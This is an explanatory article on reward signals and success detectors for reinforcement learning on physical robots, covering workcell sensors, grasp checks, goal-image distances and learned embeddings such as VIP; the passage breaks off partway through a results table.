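# Reward signals and success detection for reinforcement learning on real robots

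## What a reward is and why a physical robot does not come with one

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score for the result, called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. In a video game or simulation, the software that runs the world computes the reward. A physical robot has no such software, so its builders have to supply the reward with a sensor, a trained image classifier, a large model that scores video of the attempt, or a person with a button. A device or model that determines whether the task is done is called a success detector.

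### The learning problem

A robot arm in front of a cabinet is told to open the middle drawer. The arm's policy is the program, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes (camera images and its own joint angles) to its next action. Each attempt at the task, also called an episode or rollout, runs from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. At every step $t$ the learning algorithm receives a number, the reward $r_t$. A sparse reward is 0 until the drawer opens and 1 when it does. A dense reward also changes before the drawer opens, for example as the gripper nears the handle.

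Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write this quantity as

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}^\pi$ is the average over the episodes that policy $\pi$ produces, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a drawer that opens at step 40 contributes about 0.67 to the sum and one that opens at step 60 about 0.55, so the faster policy has the higher sum. The task enters the formula only through $r_t$, so the algorithm will increase whatever $r_t$ measures, even if that is not the drawer opening.

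The same expectation, taken from the current state onward, is the value of that state, and a learned prediction of it is a value function. The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses chess as an example. If the only reward is for winning, the value function predicts the chance of a win from the current board. This prediction helps because rewards often arrive long after the action that determined them. In another of the company's examples, a robot fails to fit a portafilter (the handled filter holder) into an espresso machine, and the cause may be a grasp at the wrong angle much earlier. A good value function would drop at the bad grasp. However, a value function learns from rewards, so if they are wrong, its predictions will be wrong too.

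### Reading the drawer and inferring it

In simulation, the reward for the drawer task takes a few lines of code and no camera. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on this task in the physics simulator MuJoCo. An episode succeeds when the middle drawer has slid out at least 54 mm, a distance the program reads from the simulated joint. If the requested task fails and the arm instead pulls the partly open upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the episode counts as a wrong-object failure.

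Somebody still has to define "open", and simulators differ. *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, requires the drawer's sliding joint to reach full extension. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.mobile_manipulation.open_cabinet_drawer*, the description gives the target as 90%, but the code sets it to 75%. The success test also requires the drawer to be nearly still. The same file computes a dense reward from the simulator's state: up to 1 point for bringing the gripper close to the handle, 2 points once the drawer has moved at all, up to 2 more in proportion to how far it has opened, and a total of 5 once it passes the target. The drawer can earn the full 5 while still moving, so the dense reward and the success test disagree slightly.

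Roboticists call such readings privileged information, because a robot outside the simulator has no access to them. USC's *From Generalists to Specialists*, which argues for reinforcement learning on hardware, lists learning a reward without them among the hurdles. The encoders in a robot arm measure the arm's joints but not the cabinet's. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a camera image can show an object's shape while leaving its friction or contact state uncertain, and that a reaching arm may block the camera's view of its target. They also warn that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. If the hand has moved back 60 mm with its fingers shut, the drawer may have come with it, or the fingers may have slipped off the handle.

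### From the drawer to the learner

Rewarding a real robot involves several steps. Something happens to the drawer, sensors record part of it, a person or program judges the record, a rule turns the judgement into a number, and the learning algorithm acts on the number. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

A task's definition can leave unclear whether the event to be rewarded has happened. The drawer may slide out far enough but roll back once the arm lets go, or the arm may open both the requested drawer and the one above it. Luo and colleagues encountered the second case. Their wrong-object count excludes successful episodes in which the upper drawer also opened, so they counted every opening of that drawer separately.

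Sensing fails when the recorded data doesn't show whether the task succeeded, perhaps because the forearm hides the drawer front or the last frame comes too early. Someone has to decide how the judge should handle such cases. *WorldOracle* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the results of a robot's actions, includes instructions to count a drawer in an image as open only when there is clear geometric evidence that its body is out, and to treat it as closed when there are no strong cues.

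Even with a perfect view, a model may recognise that a drawer is open but miss that it is the wrong one. Luo and colleagues note that vision-language models, which take images with text and answer in text, have documented weaknesses in spatial reference, which includes words like "middle". The *WorldOracle* instructions identify drawers by colour and forbid position words.

The next step is to convert the result into a number. Many detectors produce a score, and the designer picks a threshold above which the score counts as success. Robometer, a reward model that scores robot video, can be used in more than one way. Luo and colleagues used its estimated probability of success directly as the reward, while its published training recipe adds up its progress predictions and ends the episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. The two rules can give different returns for the same video.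 Finally, the learner has to determine which actions led to the reward, which is harder when the reward arrives late or at the wrong step.

Whatever their cause, errors in a yes-or-no verdict are of two kinds. A false positive is a failed attempt that the detector counts as a success, such as opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one. A false negative is a successful attempt that it counts as a failure, such as opening the middle drawer while the forearm blocks the view. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and *WorldOracle*'s rule about doubtful drawers tends to do the same. The two errors are not equally harmful in training. A false negative withholds reward from behaviour worth repeating, whereas a false positive rewards behaviour that does not do the task.

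### Four questions a reward can answer

Whether the task is done is only one question to ask about an attempt. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robot behaviour, and sorts them by the question that each model's direct output answers. Suppose the middle drawer is 27 mm out, halfway to the 54 mm mark, and the arm is still pulling.

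- Is the task done? No. The survey's name for models that answer this is Outcome, and it includes models that forecast a failure before it happens.
- How far along is it? About half. This is Absolute Progress.
- Which attempt is better? This one, compared with an attempt that stalled at 10 mm. The survey calls this family Relative.
- What is still to come? Perhaps two more seconds of pulling, or an 80% chance of eventual reward. This is Temporal Value, where the survey also places models that identify which stage of a long task the robot has reached.

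A fifth family, Hybrid, combines several types of output. Robometer is a hybrid because it returns a progress estimate, a success probability and a preference between two attempts.

These answers are easy to confuse because each can be a number between 0 and 1. The differences are clearest in unusual cases. If the drawer opens fully and then slides shut, the outcome goes back to "no" and progress falls, but the expected return may hardly change if the policy is good at reopening drawers. If a slow arm and a fast arm both have the drawer at 27 mm, they have made equal progress but have different times to go. Replacing the policy with a worse one lowers the expected return, although nothing in the scene has changed. A comparison of two failed attempts still ranks one above the other, although the outcome of both is "no".

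Which question matters depends on how the reward is used. Liang and colleagues observe that picking the best of several candidates requires only a correct ordering, while a policy trained on a reward optimises against it. Their survey leaves out simple sensors and older classifiers, but the same questions apply to them. For example, a switch that closes when the drawer reaches 54 mm addresses only the outcome question.

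### The person with the button

Researchers who want a trustworthy reward on a real robot usually ask a person to watch and press a button, or type a 1, if the attempt succeeds. The person understands the instruction without any training on the particular cabinet, notices when the wrong drawer opens, and can lean over to look behind the arm.

Lee and colleagues compared their own reward model, RoboReward 8B, with human rewards of this kind. They started from a policy trained on demonstrations and ran reinforcement learning on a real WidowX arm. On one task, pulling out a drawer, the starting policy succeeded in 10% of trials. Reinforcement learning raised that to 90% with human rewards, 80% with rewards from RoboReward 8B, and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. Each figure is based on 20 trials, so human rewards led RoboReward 8B by only two trials.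 The human advantage was larger on a second task, placing a toy monkey on a towel, where success rose from 5% to 75% with human rewards, 50% with RoboReward 8B, and 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

Human labels are close to the ground truth (whether the task was really done) but not identical to it. People can't tell 53 mm from 54 mm by eye. They also grade partial progress unevenly, which is one reason Lee and colleagues chose a five-level scale over a continuous one.

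The larger difficulty is the number of attempts to judge. Each real-robot run in *RoboReward* lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps to an episode, which makes at least 86 attempts, few enough for one person to judge. Each of the main simulated training runs in *CriticHack* took 5,040 episodes. At ten seconds a verdict, a run of that size would need fourteen hours of judging, and Luo and colleagues repeated their main comparison over eight runs for each of two rewards. Each new task would need its own judging. USC argues that human labels, demonstrations and resets (putting the scene back so that the robot can try again) cannot keep pace with the diversity of real environments. Given those episode counts, that seems right for any robot meant to keep learning after it leaves the laboratory.

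### Why not train in simulation?

One response is to avoid the problem by doing reinforcement learning in simulation. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder argues that robot learning will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation of human data followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" in a route that goes from the real world to a traditional simulator and back. He argues that imitation alone leaves robots unreliable and that people cannot keep correcting a model by hand for every new task. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) adds that failures on hardware are slow to identify and costly to recover from. World Labs had just taken over a simulation company and has an interest in this conclusion, but these problems with hardware are real.

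The simulator already holds the drawer's position, so judging the outcome for a reward takes almost no computation and is exact for the simulated drawer. Training in simulation has also had clear successes. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) recounts how the company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk and transferred the result to a physical one, which walked without further adjustment.

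A reward that is free to read can still be expensive to design. According to Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, current methods for training in simulation and transferring to hardware rely on extensive engineering of rewards, practice schedules and demonstrations for each task. The other obstacle is the simulator's physics. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines the sim-to-real gap as the mismatch between two transition rules,

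$$x^{\text{sim}}_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(x_t,u_t,e), \qquad x^{\text{real}}_{t+1} = f_{\text{real}}(x_t,u_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action and $e$ the simulator's parameters, such as mass. For a drawer, the mismatch might lie in the friction of the runners or the play in the handle. A policy can earn a perfectly accurate reward in the left-hand world for a pull that slips in the right-hand one. The journalist Lee reports that the strategy which worked for walking works less well for many other tasks.

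*CriticHack* gives a rough measure of how well simulated training transfers to a real robot on the drawer task. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success in simulation by 13.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. When Luo and colleagues ran three of the resulting policies on a physical Franka arm with no further training, they succeeded in 20.0% of 120 trials, against 10.8% for the starting policy. That gain of 9.2 points is about two thirds of the gain in simulation. The samples are small and cover only one task, but the result suggests that simulated training is useful but not sufficient.

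Training on hardware removes the mismatch because the robot practises on the cabinet it will have to open. It also lets a general-purpose policy specialise in the place where it works, which is USC's main reason for wanting to train on hardware. Gao and colleagues note that it takes time, equipment, energy and often human supervision, and that a failed attempt may damage something. Even if Vedder's forecast proves right, somebody will have to check whether the real drawer opened, because a simulator cannot measure how policies trained in it perform outside it.

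## Sensors that measure success in the workcell

The most direct way to check whether a real drawer has opened is to put a sensor on it. An encoder on the runner would measure the same distance that a simulator reads from the drawer's joint. Most cabinets have no encoder, but the learning algorithm needs the reward only during training. As long as the policy never receives the encoder's readings, engineers can add sensors to the workcell (the robot's station, with its fixtures and objects) for training and remove them before deployment.

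### Hiding the sensor from the policy

In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), a three-fingered hand learned to turn a tap-like valve until its coloured part pointed right. A small motor on the valve moved it to a random angle before each attempt and supplied the true angle for the reward, while the policy received only camera images. Training took 20 hours, compared with 3 hours when the policy received the valve's angle instead of images. The policy trained on images does not need the motor after training.

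Other setups make more use of sensors during training. *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019) describes training two policies at once, one on quantities computed from sensor data and the other on raw images. The sensor-based policy learns faster, and its behaviour helps the image-based policy learn. The image-based policy can then run on two off-the-shelf cameras. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a small humanoid to walk while a robot arm held it up on elastic ropes. They gave the rope forces to the critic, a value function used only in training, but not to the policy.

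Sensors built into the robot don't need to be hidden from the policy, because they stay with the robot. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. In one comparison, the policy succeeded on 53% of grasps with camera images alone, and on 70% when it also received the gripper's height and whether the gripper was open.

### Doors and valves

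Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, taught two arms to pull open a door by its handle. They fixed an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses rotation and acceleration, to the back of the door. The reward at each step had the form

$$r = -c_1\, d(h, e) + c_2\,\big(d_i - d(q_o, q)\big) - c_3\, u^\top u.$$

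The first term penalises the distance between the arm's tip $e$ and the handle's resting position $h$. In the second term, $q$ is the measured orientation and $q_o$ is the orientation when open. The offset $d_i$ makes this term zero for a closed door and positive as the door opens the right way. The last term penalises large motor commands $u$. After about 2.5 hours of practice with two robots, the policy opened the door in all 20 trials. A single robot needed more than 4 hours.

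The policy also received the IMU reading, so the sensor had to stay on the door after training. An IMU's reading also drifts, because it obtains angles by adding up small rotations and the errors add up too. Gravity provides a reference for correcting tilt, but not for rotation about a vertical axis, which is how a door turns. The simplest remedy is to reset the reading whenever the door is known to be shut. The IMU also does not measure how the door was opened, so a policy that caught the door's edge with the robot's forearm would earn the same second term.

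An encoder, which reads a shaft's angle directly, doesn't drift in this way. It can still be wrong by a constant amount if its coupling slips. Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ROBEL*, built a low-cost three-fingered hand and a set of tasks for it, including turning an object to a target angle. Their reward for turning is

$$r = -5|\Delta\theta| - \|\theta_{\text{nom}} - \theta\| - \|\dot\theta\| + 10\cdot\mathbb{1}(|\Delta\theta|<0.25) + 50\cdot\mathbb{1}(|\Delta\theta|<0.1),$$

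where $\Delta\theta$ is the object's remaining angle in radians. The next two terms keep the fingers near a neutral pose and moving slowly. Each $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the last two terms are bonuses for getting close.

The object's angle does not measure how turning affects the hand. Ahn and colleagues therefore counted breaches of position, speed and current limits separately, and found that policies that succeeded at continuous turning still had many breaches. Their valve policies also received the object's angle as an input, unlike the image-based policy with the motorised valve.

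### From encoder count to reward

Suppose the valve starts at 0, the target is half a turn (3.142 radians), and an encoder with 4,096 positions per turn sends ten readings a second. Dividing the count by 4,096 and multiplying by $2\pi$ gives the angle. Leaving out the two terms for the fingers, the *ROBEL* formula gives these rewards:

| Encoder count | Angle (rad) | Remaining error (rad) | Reward |
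|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.571 | 1.571 | −7.9 |
| 1,900 | 2.915 | 0.227 | 8.9 |
| 1,997 | 3.063 | 0.078 | 59.6 |

The tolerance of 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, is about 65 encoder counts, so a flicker of one or two counts changes the result only at the edge of the window. The tolerance should also be wider than any play between the encoder and the valve, or a correctly placed valve will sometimes fail the check.

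A bigger problem is that a valve can trigger the bonuses while spinning past the target. At 2 radians a second, it crosses the whole 0.2-radian window in a tenth of a second, long enough for one reading to land inside. Electrical engineers have a similar problem with switches, whose contacts bounce as they close, and solve it by waiting for the signal to settle, which is called debouncing. For a sparse reward on the valve, the program could give a reward of 1 only after six consecutive readings inside the window, which span half a second. A valve drifting through at constant speed would then have to move slower than 0.4 radians a second to count.

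With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the five-step delay reduces the reward's discounted value by about 5%. An attempt that reaches the target 0.3 seconds before the time limit is also recorded as a false negative, unless the program keeps reading the sensor after the arm stops. Ahn and colleagues instead judged success from the last step alone, so a valve that was still turning would count as a success if it was inside the window at that step.

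A success test must also handle the sign of the error correctly. Ahn and colleagues' formula for final success omits the absolute-value bars around the error. An untouched valve has an error of −3.14, which is less than 0.1, so it would count as a success under the formula as printed. Their description of the test shows that this is only a mistake in notation, but the same mistake in code would reward a policy for doing nothing.

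### Plugs and piano keys

Some tasks produce a signal that can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (Schoettler, Nair and colleagues, 2019) trained an arm to insert a USB plug, with a reward of 1 when the connection was live and transmitting and 0 otherwise. The policy received only the gripper's position and the vertical force on it, so after training it can work on sockets that no computer is monitoring.

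Their best-balanced policy trained with this reward added learned corrections to a simple hand-written controller. It succeeded in 88% of 25 trials when it had the socket's exact position, and in 84% when that position was off by up to 1 mm. The hand-written controller alone succeeded in 100% and 60% of trials under the same two conditions. A second learning algorithm, given the same reward and controller, reached 100% and 36%. An exact reward therefore did not guarantee a policy that tolerates small position errors.

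A live connection is about as close to ground truth as a sensor gets, but it does not reveal a cracked housing or a bent shell. A policy might also hold the plug at a slant so that the contacts touch briefly, which is a reason to require a steady signal. Schoettler and colleagues found that wear made the plug smoother and easier to insert, so they replaced it periodically. Otherwise, the success rate could rise without any change in the policy, even though every reward was correct.

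Of the three connector types tested, only the USB connection could be detected automatically. Industrial researchers still face this limitation. For a connector-insertion task, *SHaRe-RL* (2025) describes a reward based either on vertical distance to the target or on a trained success classifier. Vertical distance is easy to calculate from the arm's joint positions, but it is based on the gripper's height rather than the plug's. If the plug slides up between the fingers, the gripper can reach the right height while the plug is still outside the socket.

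In *HandelBot*, Xie, Qi and Sadigh (2026) trained two robot hands to play an electronic keyboard, whose MIDI output lists the keys being pressed. On the real robot, that output was the only source of reward. They started from movements learned in simulation, corrected the sideways aim of the fingers, and then ran reinforcement learning for 30 to 60 minutes per song. Across five songs, the full method's F1 score, which falls for both wrong and missed keys, was 1.8 times that of the simulated movements played directly. The score for each song is the best average reached at any check during training, so it somewhat overstates performance.

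MIDI records which key was pressed but not which finger pressed it, so Xie and colleagues had to assume that the finger further left had pressed the lower key. A reward based on MIDI also gives no credit for a near miss. Their reward in simulation included a term for being close to the right key, which the real keyboard could not provide, and this is one reason why starting from simulation helped. A key-press reward also doesn't discourage pressing too hard. Policies trained in simulation without further tuning sometimes pressed forcefully and got stuck on a key, and a separate collision checker stopped the fingers from pressing too deep during training.

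### Checking a grasp by letting go

Gripper readings alone cannot confirm a grasp, so Kalashnikov and colleagues used an ordinary camera to check for one. After each attempt, the arm moved out of view and the camera photographed the bin. The robot then tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin, and the camera took a second photograph. The two images should match if the gripper had been empty, so the attempt received a reward of 1 if enough pixels differed. The policy also had to end the attempt with the gripper above a set height, and each earlier step carried a penalty of 0.05 to encourage quick grasps.

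This check labelled 580,000 grasps by seven robots, over about 800 robot-hours, with no person judging them. After a further 28,000 grasps, the policy succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects it had not seen in training. The check worked for about 1,000 training objects, which sensors attached to the objects could not have done.

When Kalashnikov and colleagues reviewed 28 attempts by the best policy that the test had labeled failures, 3 turned out to be successes. They noted that the test may miss small objects, because dropping one changes few pixels. Reviewing failures cannot uncover false positives, which could occur if something else changed between the photographs, such as the lighting or the position of a ball that the arm left rolling. A policy that learned to set balls rolling could in principle collect rewards with an empty gripper, although Kalashnikov and colleagues did not report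 this. The test also does not identify which object the robot picked up, so it would need an addition for instructions such as "pick up the red block".

### Speed, position and force

Walking tasks require measuring the robot's own motion. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged robot from scratch in about 20 minutes, on surfaces including grass and a hiking trail. The reward was 1 while forward speed stayed between a target and twice that target. It fell towards 0 outside that range, and a small penalty discouraged turning. Under this formula, a robot standing still would earn half the maximum, so a robot that tries to walk and falls can earn less than one that stands still.

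In early experiments, the robot dived onto its head. The reward was based on speed along the robot's own forward direction, so pitching quickly towards the ground earned a high reward. Smith and colleagues fixed this by counting only motion parallel to the ground. They also set the reward to 0 whenever the feet lost contact with the ground, which happened when someone picked the robot up to move it.

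An HTC Vive, a virtual-reality tracking system, measured speed in the first indoor runs. It could not be used outdoors, so later runs used an onboard estimate that combined acceleration with leg movement. This estimate was much less accurate and consistently too low, yet the robot still learned to walk. A consistent bias does limited harm if faster walking still gets a higher reward, but an error that depends on the robot's behaviour is more dangerous. For example, estimates from leg movement generally assume that the standing foot stays put, so feet that slide backwards could register as progress.

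The Vive is a form of motion capture, in which external sensors track a device or markers on a moving body. Such systems are accurate but confined to one room, and they lose track when something blocks the view. They can also measure the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues' humanoid walked on a treadmill, so its speed relative to the room was close to zero however well it walked. They used the treadmill's speed $v$ instead, with the reward

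$$r = \exp\big(-100\,(v - v_{\text{target}})^2\big).$$

A controller adjusted the treadmill according to the pull on the ropes and the robot's lean, to keep pace with it. Twenty minutes of training roughly doubled the walking speed. But when the arm held the robot high throughout training, the reward climbed quickly because the robot was relying on the ropes. Performance then collapsed once the arm came down. Lowering the arm gradually during training solved the problem.

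Fiducial markers, which are printed black-and-white squares, are a cheaper way to track objects. A calibrated camera can work out a square's position and orientation from its corners. A finger over one corner, glare, or motion blur can prevent the camera from detecting the marker. Markers also break the rule about hiding the sensor, because they appear in the policy's own camera images. A policy may learn to rely on the marker and fail when someone removes it, so the marker should face a camera that only the reward uses. If the marker peels off, moving the sticker to the target would count as moving the object.

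Force sensors measure contact directly. In a second task, Hu and colleagues' humanoid hung from the arm and learned to swing by moving its legs. The reward program found the strongest rhythm in the last 1,000 force readings and compared its size with the value expected for a 30-degree swing. The robot learned to swing within 15 minutes. During parts of training, the arm also moved in time with the swing, so some of the measured force came from the arm. Training with this help still gave the best result, apparently because it gave the critic examples of good swings.

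Load cells, the force sensors in kitchen scales, could measure how much water a robot has poured into a bowl. A gripper leaning on the rim would also add to the reading, and a policy could learn to raise the reading that way. The program should therefore read the scale only after the arm has moved away. Load cells and wrist sensors also drift, so Schoettler and colleagues recalibrated their force readings before every attempt. Hu and colleagues had no measurement of the force between foot and ground, and suggested putting a force plate under the treadmill.

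### Timing and second opinions

Rewards and camera images often arrive through different devices with different delays. At ten control steps a second, a reward that arrives 150 milliseconds late belongs to an action one or two steps back. This hardly matters for a single reward at the end of an attempt, if the program waits for it. For a dense reward, the program should stamp every reading and image with the time from one clock and match them afterwards. Time stamps cannot remove the delay that comes from calculating over many past readings, as the calculation for swinging does.

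A delay before the success check can also change its result. Kalashnikov and colleagues describe a robot that lifted a toy octopus by one leg. The policy ended the attempt with the toy in the air, but the toy slipped out as the arm kept rising, so the check recorded a failure. They suggested ending attempts at a greater height, so that weak grasps fail while the policy can still respond.

A second sensor can catch the first one's errors. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents wrote the reward programs for several tasks after receiving a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. For pin insertion, the agents combined visual alignment, gripper height and estimated force. For threading a zip tie, they used two camera views to prevent false positives and brought the delay below 150 milliseconds.

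Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Suppose their errors are independent. If one sensor passes 5% of failures and the other 4%, both will pass only 0.2%. If each misses 3% of successes, the pair will reject about 6%. But two cameras behind the same robot forearm probably make correlated errors, and a policy in training may learn to produce failures that both sensors pass.

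### What a cell costs, and where sensors run out

The sensor often costs less than the labor and equipment needed to use it. Someone has to mount and calibrate it, write the reward and replace what breaks. *ROBEL*'s three-fingered hand cost $3,500 and took four hours to build. Over a year and roughly 14,000 training hours at two sites, the project bought about 190 motors for its robots and broke 29, figures that include early development. Hu and colleagues needed an industrial arm, a force sensor and a programmable treadmill to train one small humanoid, and they still designed each task's training schedule by hand.

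Some instruments spread their cost over more tasks than others. A MIDI keyboard works for any song and a bin camera for a wide range of objects, but an IMU on a door covers only that door. *ENPIRE*'s coding agents reduce the programming work, though a person still has to supply examples and install the hardware. I would expect a dedicated sensor to repay its cost easily in a factory that inserts the same connector all year. Dedicated sensors are much less suitable for a household robot with hundreds of tasks.

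Some tasks have no convenient measure of success. Whether a towel is properly folded depends on where its whole surface lies, but a scale gives the same reading for a folded towel and a crumpled one. Markers on the corners may end up inside the fold, and stiff sensors in the fabric would change how it bends. When a robot wipes a stain, the residue may weigh too little for a load cell to detect. A force sensor in the wrist measures only how hard the robot presses, so a policy rewarded for pressing and moving could scrub a clean part of the table. The reward should depend on how the table looks afterwards, which requires a camera and some way to judge the picture.

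## Goal images and distances between images

The simplest way to describe the result a user wants is a goal image, a photograph of the scene as it should look when the task is done. For example, someone folds a towel, photographs it, unfolds it and lets the robot practise. The reward rises as the robot's camera image gets closer to the photograph. Nobody has to write a definition of "folded" or attach a sensor, and a new task needs only a new photograph. However, measuring how close two images are is difficult.

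### Comparing pixels

Suppose a camera takes black-and-white pictures of a dark arm pushing a dark puck across a white table. The arm covers 600 pixels and the puck covers 40. In the goal image, the puck sits on its target and the arm rests on the left. A program measures each picture's distance from the goal image by counting the pixels that differ.

| Final image | Differences from the arm | Differences from the puck | Total |
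|---|---|---|---|
| Puck on target, arm resting on the right | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Puck never moved, arm resting on the left | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Anything out of place adds to the distance between the images twice, once where it should be and once where it is. The distance is therefore 15 times smaller for the failed attempt than for the successful one, and a policy trained on this reward would learn to park the arm.

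Moving the arm out of view before each picture would fix the final comparison, but it would not help during the attempt, when a dense reward has to guide the arm. The puck also contributes the same 80 pixels at 30 cm from the target as at 10 cm. The count falls only once the puck overlaps its outline in the photograph, so the reward would not change for most of the push.

### Comparing compressed images

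Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, compared compressed versions of the images instead. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the encoder tends to keep what varies most between pictures, such as the positions of the arm and puck. The reward is

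$$r = -\lVert e(s) - e(g) \rVert,$$

where $e$ is the encoder, $s$ the current image and $g$ the goal image. Researchers call the space of these lists a latent space, and each list an embedding.

The autoencoder also supplied goals for practice, the "imagined goals" of the title. The program drew a random point in the latent space, treated it as the embedding of a goal image, and had the policy try to reach it. It could also replace the goal attached to a recorded movement and recompute the reward, so that one movement trained the policy for many goals.

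A real Sawyer arm learned to reach goal positions in about an hour. In a harder task, pushing a puck, the arm left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its goal over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline rewarded by pixel error. The baseline's policy also took raw pixels as input, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But in a simulated comparison that changed only the reward, the policy learned faster with latent distance than with pixel error.

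The autoencoder is trained to reproduce pixels, so a small puck can still matter less than a large arm. Its embeddings are also unreliable for scenes unlike its training images, so Nair and colleagues kept retraining it as the policy reached new places. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that the method also assumes the robot can reach every imagined goal at any time. But if the table holds a blue puck, the robot cannot reach a goal image with a red one by pushing.

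### Learning from the order of frames

Video contains information that single pictures lack, namely which frames came first. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed the same scenes from two viewpoints and trained an embedding $f$ to satisfy

$$\lVert f(x^a)-f(x^p)\rVert^2 + m < \lVert f(x^a)-f(x^n)\rVert^2.$$

Here $x^a$ and $x^p$ show the same moment from different cameras, $x^n$ shows another moment in the same video, and $m$ is a required margin. The network must give the two views of one moment similar embeddings even though they look different. It must also separate neighbouring frames that look similar, which pushes it to represent whatever changed between them, such as the level of liquid in a cup.

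The reward used a whole video as the goal. At each step $t$, the program compared the robot's embedding $w_t$ with the embedding $v_t$ of the matching frame in a human demonstration:

$$R = -\alpha\lVert w_t-v_t\rVert^2 - \beta\sqrt{\varepsilon+\lVert w_t-v_t\rVert^2}.$$

The first term dominates when the two are far apart, and the second keeps the reward sensitive when they are close. A KUKA arm learned to pour beads from one human video after ten rounds of ten attempts. Sermanet and colleagues weighed the poured beads to check the result but did not use the weight in the reward. The arm failed to learn with the other embeddings they tried, including one that did not use the correspondence between the two cameras.

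Each task had its own embedding, and the one for pouring needed about an hour of video of pouring and related movements, including 20 minutes of robot arms. Matching frames by step number also ties the robot to the demonstrator's pace, so a robot that pours correctly but starts two seconds late would lose reward throughout.

### Counting the steps between two images

A more direct use of time is to predict how many steps separate two states. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019), Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues trained a network $d$ on pairs of images from the robot's own attempts by minimising

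$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(d(s_i,s_j)-(j-i))^2\big].$$

If one image comes from step 12 of an attempt and another from step 40, the correct distance between them is 28 steps. The reward is the negative of the predicted distance to the goal.

This distance ignores the risk of failure, which Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate with two routes to a goal. One takes two steps but sometimes leads to a dead end, while the other takes three steps and always works. The training pairs come only from attempts that reached the second state, so the risky route has a distance of 2 however often it fails. A policy that moved to the state with the smallest distance would always choose the risky route. They therefore trained the policy to minimise the total distance over the whole attempt, so that getting stuck far from the goal increases the total. This still depends on the network predicting a large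 distance from dead ends, although it has no examples of the robot getting from there to the goal.

The test used the three-fingered hand that Ahn and colleagues had built, and the task was to turn a valve by 180 degrees. An operator looked at the final images of several recent attempts and picked the one closest to the desired result as the new goal, so nobody had to stage a goal photograph. The operator did this ten times in the first four hours of an eight-hour run. By the end, the hand turned the valve from camera images about as accurately as it did under a policy rewarded with the valve's true angle. The method also matched one that trained a classifier on 20 photographs of the finished task.

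Choosing goals from recent attempts also helps because the network's distances are reliable only for states like those in its training data. But the distances depend on the current policy, so the network needs new training attempts as the policy changes. Newer models predict the time remaining in a task from a written instruction, without retraining for each robot.

### VIP: a distance learned from human video

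Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) tried to learn one distance for many tasks in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. They trained an embedding, VIP, on about 72,000 clips of people doing everyday activities, with no robot data. Each clip's last frame served as the goal, and every earlier frame had a reward of −1. The value of a frame is then minus the discounted number of frames left, and training makes the embedding distance to the last frame approximate that discounted number. With VIP's discount factor of 0.98, the distance to the last frame would ideally be 9.1 units from ten steps away and 31.8 units from fifty steps away.

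On a robot, the reward is the amount by which a step reduces the distance to the goal image:

$$R(o_t,o_{t+1};g)=\lVert\phi(o_t)-\phi(g)\rVert-\lVert\phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(g)\rVert,$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding and $o_t$ the image at step $t$. If the distances over four images are 10, 7, 8 and 3, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5. They add up to 7, the difference between the first distance and the last.

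Ma and colleagues tested this reward on four tasks with a real Franka arm. They collected 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks, and 10 demonstrations plus 20 failures for the fourth, closing a drawer. The policies imitated these recordings, giving more weight to actions with higher rewards. For comparison, other policies imitated every action equally, and some used R3M, an earlier embedding trained on the same human videos. A person judged ten trials of each policy.

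| Task | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, equal weights | R3M, weighted by reward | R3M, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
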